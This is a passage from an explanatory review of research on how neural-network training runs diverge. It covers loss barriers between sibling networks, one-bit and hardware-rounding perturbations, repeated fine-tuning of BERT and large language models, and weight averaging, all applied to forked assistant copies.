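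### Whole families share an ordering of neurons

In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from pairs of families on whether training reorders siblings' neurons after the split. They trained two VGG-16 parents from different random weights, then used only the final weights to search for the reordering of the second parent's neurons that best matched the first. This reordering reduced the barrier between the parents from about 70 per cent to between 3 and 8 per cent. It also worked about equally well on checkpoints from any earlier point in training.

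Sharma and colleagues then split children from both parents and applied the same reordering, computed from the parents, to the second parent's children. From about epoch 5, when siblings began to connect, it also aligned children across the two families. The reordering would not have fitted the children if training had scrambled their neurons after the split. However, the remaining barriers of 3 to 8 per cent would fail the 2-point test, and the paper describes the networks only as "essentially" connected.

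Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, ran the opposite comparison, with networks that split from different parents at the same step and then trained on the same data in the same order. These networks did not connect. Shared training before the split brings networks into one basin, and training on identical data afterwards cannot replace it.

### Siblings in one basin still disagree

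Fort and colleagues also measured disagreement, as the share of test images to which two networks give different labels, divided by the share one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. For error rates p and p′ and K classes, the expected share is

Z = p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) + pp′ · (K − 2)/(K − 1)

Two networks that each make 8 per cent errors on ten classes would differ on about 15 per cent of images by chance. If they actually differ on 6 per cent, their distance is 6/15, or about 0.4. A distance of 1 means that one network's mistakes don't help predict the other's.

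Siblings in the same basin were closer by this measure than siblings in different basins, but still separated. The distance was smaller for later splits, and this trend continued beyond the split time at which the barrier reached zero. These networks had trained at a constant learning rate for 200 epochs, until the distance between them stopped changing, so neither lack of time nor a falling learning rate explains the result. It is not clear why Frankle and colleagues saw no such trend in their unpruned networks.

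Yunis studied larger groups of siblings from one split, including blends of many siblings. If the split came late enough, random blends were more accurate than the siblings. But when the siblings had not learned the training set perfectly, the share of examples that all of them got right was well below their average accuracy, and it was lower still for groups from different basins. Yunis concludes that the members of one basin are "not similar functions".

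The siblings' weights also spread out in about as many independent directions as their number allows, and this was still true in a group of more than 300 LeNets. If the thousand assistants behaved like this, each would move away from the original in a different direction, and we would learn little about the rest by comparing a few. But this extrapolates from tiny networks, and the assistants would differ in much more than the order of their data.

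### How far the result generalises

Later studies confirm that siblings connect if they split late enough, but how late depends heavily on how they are trained. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs from the same random weights on MNIST. For a network with one hidden layer, the barrier on test images was 0.05 points with SGD and 2.86 with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, at a high learning rate. Warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first few epochs, reduced Adam's barrier to 0.23. For a network with four purely linear layers, the barrier with Adam was 48 points at a learning rate of 0.005 and 0.07 at 0.001. Harder datasets produced larger barriers.

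Sharma and colleagues report a similar dependence for VGG-16. It was stable from the start at a peak learning rate of 0.001 and unstable at 0.1, though the two recipes also differed in warm-up and weight decay. The percentages in the table above are therefore specific to their training recipes and can't be used to tell when a large language model would become stable.

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that very wide networks can connect without any shared training or reordering of neurons. They made VGG-11 16 times wider than usual and ResNet-20 32 times wider, then averaged pairs of networks trained from different random weights. The averaged VGG-11 was only about 1.3 points less accurate than the originals, and the averaged ResNet-20 about 2.7 points. The loss barrier also nearly disappeared after they rescaled the averaged network's confidence.

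The averaged network worked because its output was close to the combined output of the two original networks. So the absence of a barrier between two very wide networks does not show that they share a training history.

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) reproduced the splitting experiment with ResNet-20 and ResNet-110. They found that the loss stays low along the line between two connected siblings, but its curvature is higher in the middle than at the ends. This bump in curvature still appears when the networks split late enough in training that there is no loss barrier between them.

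The bump matters because training is noisy. Imagine a valley with a level floor whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. SGD noise keeps knocking the network against the walls, and on average the rebounds push it towards the wider parts. In a simplified model, Di Carlo and colleagues show that this acts like an extra loss of

T · ln g

where g is the steepness of the walls and T is the strength of the noise, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. They tested the effect on low-loss curved paths between independently trained networks. Networks that started partway along a path, and that the experimenters kept close to it, drifted back to the nearer end, even where this meant climbing to a slightly higher loss. If the same holds on the straight line between siblings, which they did not test directly, two siblings in one basin would tend to stay apart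 under further training, although nothing in the loss separates them.

The largest limit of these experiments is that all siblings learn from the same images, whereas training one assistant on a tax lawyer's text and another on a school's would keep pushing them in different directions. Frankle and colleagues mention an earlier result by Nagarajan and Kolter, who trained small networks from the same starting weights on separate parts of MNIST and found no barrier between them, but both parts contain the same kind of digits. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reverses the original design by keeping the SGD noise identical and changing the data.

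Results from small image classifiers also don't reliably predict how language models behave. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can end up in different basins, even on the same task.

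## Experiments with very small changes to the weights

When copies of a network train on the same data in different orders, each step introduces a new difference between them. To separate the effect of these added differences from the effect of training itself, experimenters make one tiny change to one copy's weights, then train both copies on the same examples, in the same order and with the same random augmentations. Without the change, the copies would end up identical, so any difference at the end must have grown from it.

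### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, first measured how much each ordinary source of randomness makes training runs differ. For each source, such as the starting weights or the data order, they trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 in 100 runs that varied only that source. In each of another 100 runs, they made the smallest possible change to one weight in the first layer, moving it to the next number that the 32-bit format can store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They repeated the test with a small language model trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

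| What differed between runs | CIFAR-10: spread of accuracy (points) | CIFAR-10: pairwise disagreement | Penn Treebank: spread of perplexity | Penn Treebank: pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 0.20 | 17.3% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | – | – |
| Random alterations of images | 0.23 | 10.7% | – | – |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% | – | – |
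| Random operations in training | – | – | 0.19 | 17.3% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% | 0.18 | 17.4% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 0.19 | 17.7% |

The spreads are standard deviations, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss (about 75 for this model). Each source of variability alone produces as much variability as all of them together, and so does changing a single bit in the weights. Summers and Dinneen conclude that training amplifies any difference, so its origin hardly matters.

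In one pair of networks, the accuracy gap grew quickly, from 0.2 points after the first epoch to 2.3 after the second and 10.4 after the third, although both networks finished at about 90 per cent. On ImageNet, a one-bit change led to 20.6 per cent disagreement, against 20.7 per cent for all sources of variation together. On the easier MNIST digits, the one-bit change had about half the effect of all sources together (0.30 against 0.56 per cent). In a purely linear model, which has a convex loss, it changed no test predictions.

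Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the test by multiplying one random weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, pairs of networks that differed only by this change disagreed on 5.14 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.19 per cent for pairs with entirely different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). The gap was wider in short runs, where the rates were 7.0 to 7.5 per cent and about 8.5 per cent respectively, so a tiny change needs some training time to have its full effect.

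### Rounding differences in ordinary hardware

Changes this small also happen unintentionally in ordinary training. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and the order in which they combine the partial sums can vary with scheduling and batch size.

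In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues measured the effect of rounding alone. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 five times with the same starting weights, data order and image augmentations. On GPUs, the weights diverged within 100 steps, and the trained networks disagreed on 3.7 per cent of test images. On CPUs, the same procedure produced no disagreement.

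The 3.7 per cent is about half of the 7.7 per cent they found on GPUs when the starting weights also differed, whereas in Summers and Dinneen's runs rounding alone had the full effect. It is unclear why the two studies differ, but Jordan's results suggest that the length of training may be part of the reason.

Engineers can remove this source of divergence by using reproducible arithmetic, which made operations about 15 per cent slower in the GPU library that Summers and Dinneen tested. Different types of GPU can still round differently, so *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes recording the rounding choice whenever a result lies close to a rounding boundary. Someone repeating the training on other hardware can then copy that choice. Without such measures, two copies of an assistant would probably not keep identical weights even if they learned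 from identical conversations.

### Perturbing a network partway through training

Summers and Dinneen changed the weights before training began, and Kwok and colleagues also changed them during training. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for t steps, copied it, perturbed one copy and trained both to the end with identical training noise. One kind of perturbation moved the weights along the gradient of a randomly drawn mini-batch, much like one extra training step, and the other added random numbers to the weights. They scaled both kinds to a chosen fraction of the overall size of the weights at initialisation.

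At initialisation, a mini-batch perturbation of 0.01 per cent produced a large loss barrier between the finished networks. Changing a single weight out of roughly a million also did so, although this is a smaller disturbance than hardware rounding causes. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5 per cent of the way through training (about 125 steps). Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10 per cent of the initial scale produced any barrier. After the opening steps, the direction of the perturbation also mattered, and random noise produced smaller barriers than a mini-batch gradient of the same size.

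Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower these barriers. The same method does lower barriers between networks with different starting weights, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions. Kwok and colleagues can't rule out that a better matching method would succeed, but the copies' internal representations also differed more when the barriers were higher, which supports the interpretation that their functions differed.

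They also looked for training settings that would prevent the effect. A warm-up ten times longer and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers from perturbations at initialisation. The paper's main text and appendix give opposite results for batch size and weight decay.

The sharp early drop in sensitivity seems to conflict with another of Summers and Dinneen's experiments. They trained networks identically for some epochs, then let one source of randomness vary. The final accuracies were spread almost as widely when the variation began after 50 of 500 epochs as when it began at the start.

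The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. In Summers and Dinneen's runs the randomness kept varying until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made a single change. The experiments also used different measures, and siblings with no barrier between them can still give different answers, as Fort and colleagues found. A small change late in training may no longer move a copy into another basin but may still alter some of its predictions.

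### Why the growth does not look like simple chaos

Tiny perturbations led to large final differences between Kwok and colleagues' ResNet-20 copies, but two results count against chaotic divergence as the explanation. Neither the distance nor the barrier between the copies grew exponentially. The curves for perturbations of different sizes were also nearly indistinguishable, whereas under chaotic divergence smaller perturbations would lag behind larger ones.

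Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they perturbed a copy near the start of fine-tuning by 0.001 per cent of the initial scale, the final distance between the copies was 39.4. A perturbation a thousand times larger increased it only to 40.4. Smooth divergence would make the final distance proportional to the perturbation, so it does not fit these results. There was no measurable barrier with either perturbation.

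One possible explanation is that exponential growth occurs but ends very early. If a tiny difference saturated within a few dozen steps, a graph covering 25,000 steps would mostly show the slower drift that followed. The exponential growth that Jiménez-González and colleagues measured at a very high learning rate lasted only about 30 steps. Kwok and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave the cause of the observed growth open.

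### Perturbing pretrained models

Pretrained networks are far more stable than networks trained from scratch. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from late CIFAR-100 checkpoints, the barrier was zero to two decimal places for perturbations of up to 1 per cent of the initial scale. When they went from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the barriers were at most 0.01. Starting from a checkpoint only 0.24 per cent of the way through pretraining gave results closer to those of training from scratch.

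For language models, more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of MultiBERT, a family of small language models, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and fine-tuned each on five language tasks. The checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of the tasks, QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another). It also had the highest final accuracy on both (91 per cent on QNLI, against 84 for the earliest checkpoint), so the barriers were not a sign of failed training.

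Kwok and colleagues found a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Later checkpoints from the model's 3 trillion tokens of pretraining gave higher barriers. They suggest that long pretraining may fit a model so closely to its pretraining data that the model becomes brittle. The evidence for this is thin, since each fine-tuning result averages only two runs.

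In both vision and language models, perturbations early in fine-tuning produced larger barriers than later perturbations. The thousand assistants would start to differ at the beginning of their separate training, when the models in these experiments were most sensitive.

### Sensitive moments in language-model training

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often two copies of a language model give different answers, which barriers don't show. At step 2,000 of 5,000, they copied a model with 77 million weights, perturbed one copy's weights by 10⁻⁵, and trained both copies on the same batches for another 200 steps. Although the loss had barely changed, the copies then differed on the most likely next token in 35.7 per cent of cases and on 16.2 per cent of benchmark answers. When each copy wrote text by always choosing its most likely token,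 only 0.8 per cent of the texts were identical.

The loss can stay the same because many of the changed predictions involve two tokens with almost equal probability, and swapping their order hardly affects the average loss. In generated text, however, one different token changes the context for every token after it.

The effect of the perturbation depended strongly on when it was made. After 1,000 further steps, copies from step 2,000 disagreed on about 27 per cent of next tokens, while copies from step 4,000 disagreed on 1 to 1.5 per cent. In two more training runs with other seeds, the sensitive checkpoints came at steps 1,500 and 3,500 and were not visible in the loss curve.

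Liu and colleagues also continued training a later OLMo model with 1.5 billion weights. Across perturbations at several checkpoints, copies differed on an average of 2.3 per cent of next tokens after 1,000 steps, and about 64 per cent of their generated texts were identical. These results are much closer to those from the small model's stable checkpoint than to those from its sensitive one.

The same study shows that copying the weights alone may not make an exact fork. The optimiser, AdamW, keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, which it uses to choose the next step. Perturbing either average, with the weights unchanged, separated the copies about as much as perturbing the weights. A company that wanted its assistants to start identically would therefore also have to give them the same optimiser state.

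Liu and colleagues also suppressed most of the divergence by damping the training updates at the sensitive moments. This cut next-token disagreement to 0.83 per cent and raised the share of identical texts to 88.3 per cent. However, it also increased the validation loss by 0.11, so the more consistent copies were slightly worse language models.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Jordan argues that most of the variation in accuracy between runs comes from the limited size of the test set. He trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time. The average accuracy was 94.4 per cent, and the best and worst networks were 1.4 percentage points apart. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so they were hardly any better in general.

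To estimate how much the networks' accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images, Jordan derived the formula

V = n/(n − 1) · [ Var(test error) − (1/n²) · Σᵢ Var(error on example i) ]

Here n is the number of test examples, and the variances are taken across training runs. The sum gives the variation there would be if each network's errors on different examples were independent. Subtracting it leaves the variation in underlying accuracy, which comes from some networks being better overall. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 points, but the standard deviation of underlying accuracy was only 0.033 points, so the choice of seed hardly matters to someone who wants one accurate image classifier.

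Individual predictions are less stable than overall accuracy. Of Jordan's 60,000 networks, 36.2 per cent classified one particular test image correctly and 60.7 per cent another. Both were classified correctly by 21.8 per cent, almost exactly the 22.0 per cent expected if the two results were unrelated. Overall accuracy is stable because many such differences cancel out. Two networks typically disagree on about 500 of the 10,000 test images, but by Jordan's figures their error totals typically differ by only about 20.

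Jordan also proves an earlier result linking disagreement to accuracy. The result assumes that, of the images that 30 per cent of networks label as cats, 30 per cent are cats, and that the same holds for every class and percentage. Two networks then disagree, on average, exactly as often as one network is wrong. Copies would therefore agree on easy questions and often disagree on hard ones. The result does not apply to questions without a correct answer, such as whether an assistant should refuse a borderline request.

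Even average accuracy is less stable on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that their underlying accuracy varied by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but by 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Fine-tuning itself can also be unstable. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs on a paraphrase-recognition task, the estimated variation was 0.21 points for the language model BERT-Base and 2.08 points for the larger BERT-Large. The company's assistants could therefore score similarly on its standard tests but differ in overall quality on unusual requests.

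Comparing final answers also misses differences in confidence. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares how strongly networks favour one answer over the other across the whole test set. It reports that this reveals more about the variability of training than accuracy or the disagreement rate alone.

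### How alike fully independent runs become

These differences can be compared with those between models that share only their data and training recipe. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) studied such models in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They independently trained Pythia language models from five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, and measured the average KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions throughout training.

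For about the first 16 steps, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token. They then converged sharply until about step 256, as they learned how common each token is but still mostly ignored the context. From then until about step 2,000 they diverged sharply, because each began to use context in its own way, though all of them kept getting better at predicting text. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smallest never did and finished about as far apart as they had started.

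In a ranking of sample tokens by Fehlauer and colleagues, those in the middle had a KL divergence of about 0.41 between independently trained models. After a tiny perturbation at the sensitive checkpoint, Liu and colleagues' copies reached about 0.20 within 1,000 steps, or about half that divergence. After the same perturbation at the stable checkpoint, they reached only about 0.0005, or about a thousandth of it. The models and the exact versions of the measure differ, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

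Independent models became most alike on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens they finished less alike than before training, when their predictions were all nearly uniform. These experiments did not test whether forked assistants follow the same pattern. If they do, two of them could sound alike in everyday conversation but differ on the specialised terms of tax law.

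## Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times on the same task

A company that forks a deployed assistant starts from a model that has already had long pretraining. The simplest way to study this is to fine-tune one pretrained checkpoint several times on the same dataset, changing only the random seed. In image classification, the resulting models usually end up in the same basin of the loss landscape. Fine-tuned copies of some language models instead split into groups that score similarly on ordinary test questions but differently on unusual ones.

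### Image classifiers share a basin

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on four other collections of 50,000 images each: photographs, clip art and quick sketches of 345 kinds of object, and chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. They also trained the same kind of network from random weights on each collection. Each of their comparisons uses only one pair of runs.

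They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some blends of the two did slightly better than either network. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, which shrank only slightly when both networks started from the same random weights. On the X-rays, this barrier appeared at both learning rates they tried, so a high learning rate alone doesn't explain it.

The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together in L2 distance:

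| Images | Two fine-tuned networks | Fine-tuned and pretrained network | Two networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Sketches | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |

On clip art, fine-tuning moved a network a distance of about 157 from the pretrained weights. Two networks that each moved this far in unrelated directions would end up about 222 apart. The fine-tuned networks were 178 apart, so they shared part of their movement. On the X-rays, the fine-tuned pair and the pair trained from scratch were almost equally far apart, but only the pair trained from scratch had a barrier between them.

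Neyshabur and colleagues also report that fine-tuned siblings make similar mistakes, but their counts only partly support this. On the X-rays, the fine-tuned networks and those trained from scratch were about equally accurate. The number of images that one network in a pair got right and the other got wrong was 16 to 32 per cent lower for the fine-tuned siblings than for the pair trained from scratch, depending on the condition.

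On clip art, one network was right and the other wrong on 1,203 images for the fine-tuned pair and 1,631 for the pair trained from scratch. But the fine-tuned networks were also far more accurate (74 per cent against 58), so they made fewer errors on which they could differ. About 16 per cent of a fine-tuned network's errors were on images its sibling got right, compared with 13 per cent for networks trained from scratch. Cohen's kappa for being right or wrong, calculated from the same counts, is about 0.78 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.77 for the other. On clip art, therefore, the shared checkpoint made the networks more accurate without making their mistakes noticeably more alike.

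### BERT models fall into several basins

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* tested whether language models behave the same way. It used copies of BERT fine-tuned on three tasks: 100 on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), 100 on QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same) and 48 on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English). Within each task, the copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and, for MNLI and QQP, the starting weights of the new output layer.

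The 100 MNLI models came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020), which found that such models can have similar test scores but differ widely in how they handle unfamiliar sentence structures. The later study linked these differences to basins.

To find the basins, it needed a stricter measure than the ordinary barrier. Suppose the loss along the line between two models runs 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3, 0.5. It never rises above the ends, so the ordinary barrier is zero, but there is a bump of 0.15 between the two dips. The convexity gap catches such bumps because it is the largest barrier between any two points on the line:

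CG(w₁, w₂) = max over all points u, v on the line of B(u, v)

Here B is measured against the interpolated baseline. The researchers computed this gap for every pair of models, using ordinary test data, and let a clustering algorithm divide the models into two groups. They then compared the groups on test sets designed to expose shortcuts:

| Task (measure) | Ordinary test: larger group | Ordinary test: smaller group | Unusual sentences: larger group | Unusual sentences: smaller group |
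|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (correlation with the correct labels) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

For MNLI, the unusual sentences came in pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". A model that only checks for shared words gets every such pair wrong. The 12 models in the smaller group got nearly every pair wrong, although they scored only half a point lower on the ordinary test.

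The larger group's 30 per cent is still below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Its models tended to make a different mistake, treating a sentence as implying any clause inside it. A model has to recognise clauses to make that mistake, so the researchers describe the larger group as aware of syntax and the smaller one as unaware of it.

The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. On QQP, the groups differed only slightly on the unusual sentences, and ordinary test scores predicted the grouping better. On CoLA, the second group was a single model, which did better than the rest on unfamiliar kinds of sentences.

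Longer training did not bring the groups together. During fine-tuning on QQP, models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but models well inside either group moved closer to its centre. Differences in neuron order are also unlikely to explain the separation, because an algorithm for matching neurons between runs left them in their original order.

The split depends on the model and the fine-tuning procedure. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed barriers of similar size without clear groups. With BERT, the groups largely disappeared when the researchers first trained only the new output layer and then fine-tuned the whole network. A company could take the same precaution wherever forking adds new, untrained weights to a model.

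If a company's assistants split like the MNLI models, its standard tests would probably not detect the split. Even if the company closely inspected ten of the hundred copies, it would miss all 12 unusual ones about a quarter of the time.

### Do barriers reveal different mechanisms?

The BERT groups suggest that a barrier between two models indicates that they rely on different input features. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general conjecture in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They characterise a network's mechanism by the input changes that leave its loss the same. Changing the background, for example, raises the loss of a classifier that relies on it, but not of one that recognises objects by shape. Two networks are mechanistically similar if the same changes leave their losses unaffected.

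The conjecture is that two networks with low loss on the same data must be mechanistically dissimilar if a loss barrier remains between them no matter how their neurons are reordered. Lubana and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with one hidden layer and test it in larger image classifiers.

Researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, whose position gave away the correct class. They trained networks on these pictures and then fine-tuned them on pictures without boxes. At a high learning rate, fine-tuning produced a barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks, and the fine-tuned network's predictions no longer depended on the box. At lower rates there was usually no barrier, and the predictions still depended on the box whenever it reappeared.

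This reliance on the box can be hard to see in ordinary tests. In one experiment, 60 per cent of the original training pictures had boxes, and the researchers fine-tuned the network on 2,500 pictures without them. The network then classified 76 per cent of box-free pictures correctly. But when the researchers added the box for one class to pictures from other classes, the network chose the box's class 83 per cent of the time.

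They then added two terms to the fine-tuning loss. One rewarded a barrier between the new network and the original, and the other pulled together the network's internal representations of pictures with and without boxes. With both terms, the network predicted the box's class only 9 per cent of the time and still classified 74 per cent of box-free pictures correctly. Without the barrier term, it predicted the box's class 24 per cent of the time. The barrier term made a much larger difference on CIFAR-100, where the network predicted the box's class 15 per cent of the time with the term and 82 per cent without it.

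Two networks with no barrier between them can still use different mechanisms, as a model with two inputs and no hidden layer shows. Suppose the two inputs are always equal in the training data and the correct output is their common value. One network has weights (1, 0) and uses only the first input, and another has weights (0, 1) and uses only the second. Every blend of the two has weights that add up to 1, so it is correct on the training data and there is no barrier. But if the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

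Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions but regard them as mainly theoretical, expecting them only where the two mechanisms are about equally complex. The BERT results also give a practical reason for caution, because they show that models in one basin can depend on a shortcut to quite different degrees. Within the larger MNLI group, accuracy on the unusual sentences still had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

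The conjecture is also hard to refute. RoBERTa models had barriers between them without dividing into groups on the MNLI shortcut test, but they could still differ in their response to an untested change. Because the definition concerns average loss, two mechanistically similar networks may give different answers to individual questions.

### Flat regions around large language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied the weight space around a single fine-tuned model. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and tested the altered model on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests. They call the region where the scores stay the same a basin. They did not test models on the lines between siblings from repeated fine-tuning runs.

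Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model with about 7 billion weights, scored 0.88 on programming without noise and 0.89 with noise at σ = 0.001. Its score fell to 0.74 at σ = 0.004 and to zero at σ = 0.006. The range of noise over which the score stayed flat was barely visible in a model with 0.5 billion weights, and in one with 32 billion it was nearly twice as wide as in Qwen2.5-7B.

Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples and calculated a statistical bound, because nobody can test every direction. They state with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusal score exactly unchanged at σ = 0.01. This conflicts with their list of scores, where the refusal score stays constant only up to σ = 0.001. The flat region is well supported, but its radius is uncertain by a factor of ten.

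Even the smaller radius is large compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Noise with σ = 0.001 on 7 billion weights moves a model a total distance of about 84. One pass through Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers, moved Qwen2.5-7B by only about 3.

The direction of the movement also matters. Even the smallest step the researchers tried in the most damaging direction they found reduced every score to its minimum. The damage from fine-tuning directions fell between this extreme and that of random noise. The scores behaved much as they did under random noise along the direction of the developer's own further training, which used data like the original. The flat stretch was narrower along the Alpaca direction, and the scores fell more steeply at its edge.

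The paper also derives a guarantee that holds in every direction. Let S̄(w) be the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of a model with weights w after the addition of random noise. Then for any two sets of weights,

|S̄(w₁) − S̄(w₂)| ≤ ‖w₁ − w₂‖ / (√(2π) · σ)

With σ = 0.003, a movement of 0.0075 makes the right-hand side equal to 1, and the guarantee is then vacuous. The Alpaca run moved about 400 times as far, so the stability of ordinary fine-tuning is an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't explain.

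The flatness also depends on how the model is scored. When Chen and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to text, the landscape was smooth and had no flat bottom. A test counts each answer only as right or wrong, so probabilities can shift considerably before the score changes. In one example, noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B that always chose their most likely token all refused the same harmful request, but in different words. Two sibling models in the flat region could therefore pass the same tests and still write different texts.

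It is unclear whether longer pretraining makes forks more stable. In a small GPT-2 model, the flat region widened as pretraining continued. But in the perturbation experiments on MultiBERT and OLMo, more pretraining sometimes led to larger barriers.

### What repeats from one run to the next

Researchers often study the effect of fine-tuning by comparing a model before and after a single run. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of that difference reappears when the run is repeated with another seed.

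They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 900 examples of calling software functions, training only an adapter (a small set of added weights) for 29 steps. They then gave each model the same 500 texts and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. For each model they listed the 10,000 strongest links between features in an earlier layer and features in a later one that were active together. They compared two lists by the Jaccard distance:

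D = 1 − (links on both lists) / (links on at least one list)

The distance from the original model to a fine-tuned one was 0.057 to 0.061, and the distance between two fine-tuned siblings was 0.034 to 0.038. These distances mean that fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 links and that two siblings differed in about 185. If the runs had changed entirely different links, the siblings would have differed in about 600.

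These counts imply that any two runs shared roughly 70 per cent of their changes, while the rest varied with the seed. Some of this overlap may come from links so close to the cut-off that almost any training would move them on or off the list. A repeat with Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar pattern: the fine-tuned models were about 0.045 from the original and 0.022 to 0.026 from each other.

A few runs can support only a limited statistical conclusion, however large the effect. Suppose fine-tuning changed the model no more than a new seed does, so that the original was statistically just like one more run. With k fine-tuned runs there would then be k + 1 interchangeable models, and the chance that the original is the odd one out is at most

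p = 1/(k + 1)

With four runs, the p-value can never be below 1 in 5, and reaching the usual threshold of 1 in 20 requires at least 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later made 20 runs, and the original model was farther from every run than any two runs were from each other.

Other kinds of training had less distinct effects. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), the runs were about as far from the original model as from each other. After light reinforcement learning, none of the five runs stood out from the variation between runs, although the model's accuracy on its task had improved. The runs could still share a change too small for this measure to separate from the effect of the seed.

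The measurement also depends on hardware. Analysing the same model on a different type of graphics processor could change its list of links about as much as retraining with another seed did. Chen and colleagues first concluded that longer preference training had a clearer effect, but withdrew that conclusion after repeating the analysis on a single type of processor.

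## Fine-tuning copies of one model on different data

Copies of a model fine-tuned on data from a tax lawyer and from a school differ in their training data as well as their random seeds. Much of the evidence about such copies comes from model merging, in which engineers average the weights of several fine-tuned models to combine their skills. The average of two copies performs well only if the loss is still low at the midpoint between their weights, so good performance is evidence that both have stayed in the same basin. This test is cruder than a full barrier measurement because it checks only one point.

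### Model soups and task vectors

In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned models from one checkpoint with different training settings and then averaged them. These "model soups" improved accuracy and robustness. Ilharco and colleagues then combined models fine-tuned for different tasks by adding task vectors, as Song and Zheng (2026) recount in their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. A task vector is a model's fine-tuned weights minus the weights of its checkpoint.

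Suppose a checkpoint has three weights, (1.0, 2.0, −1.0). Training one copy on tax law changes them to (1.3, 2.0, −1.1), and training another on school lessons changes them to (1.0, 1.6, −0.8). Subtracting the checkpoint from each copy gives the task vectors (0.3, 0, −0.1) and (0, −0.4, 0.2), which add up to (0.3, −0.4, 0.1). Adding this sum to the checkpoint gives (1.3, 1.6, −0.9). Adding half of it gives (1.15, 1.8, −0.95), the average of the two copies. On the third weight, the two changes have opposite signs and partly cancel.

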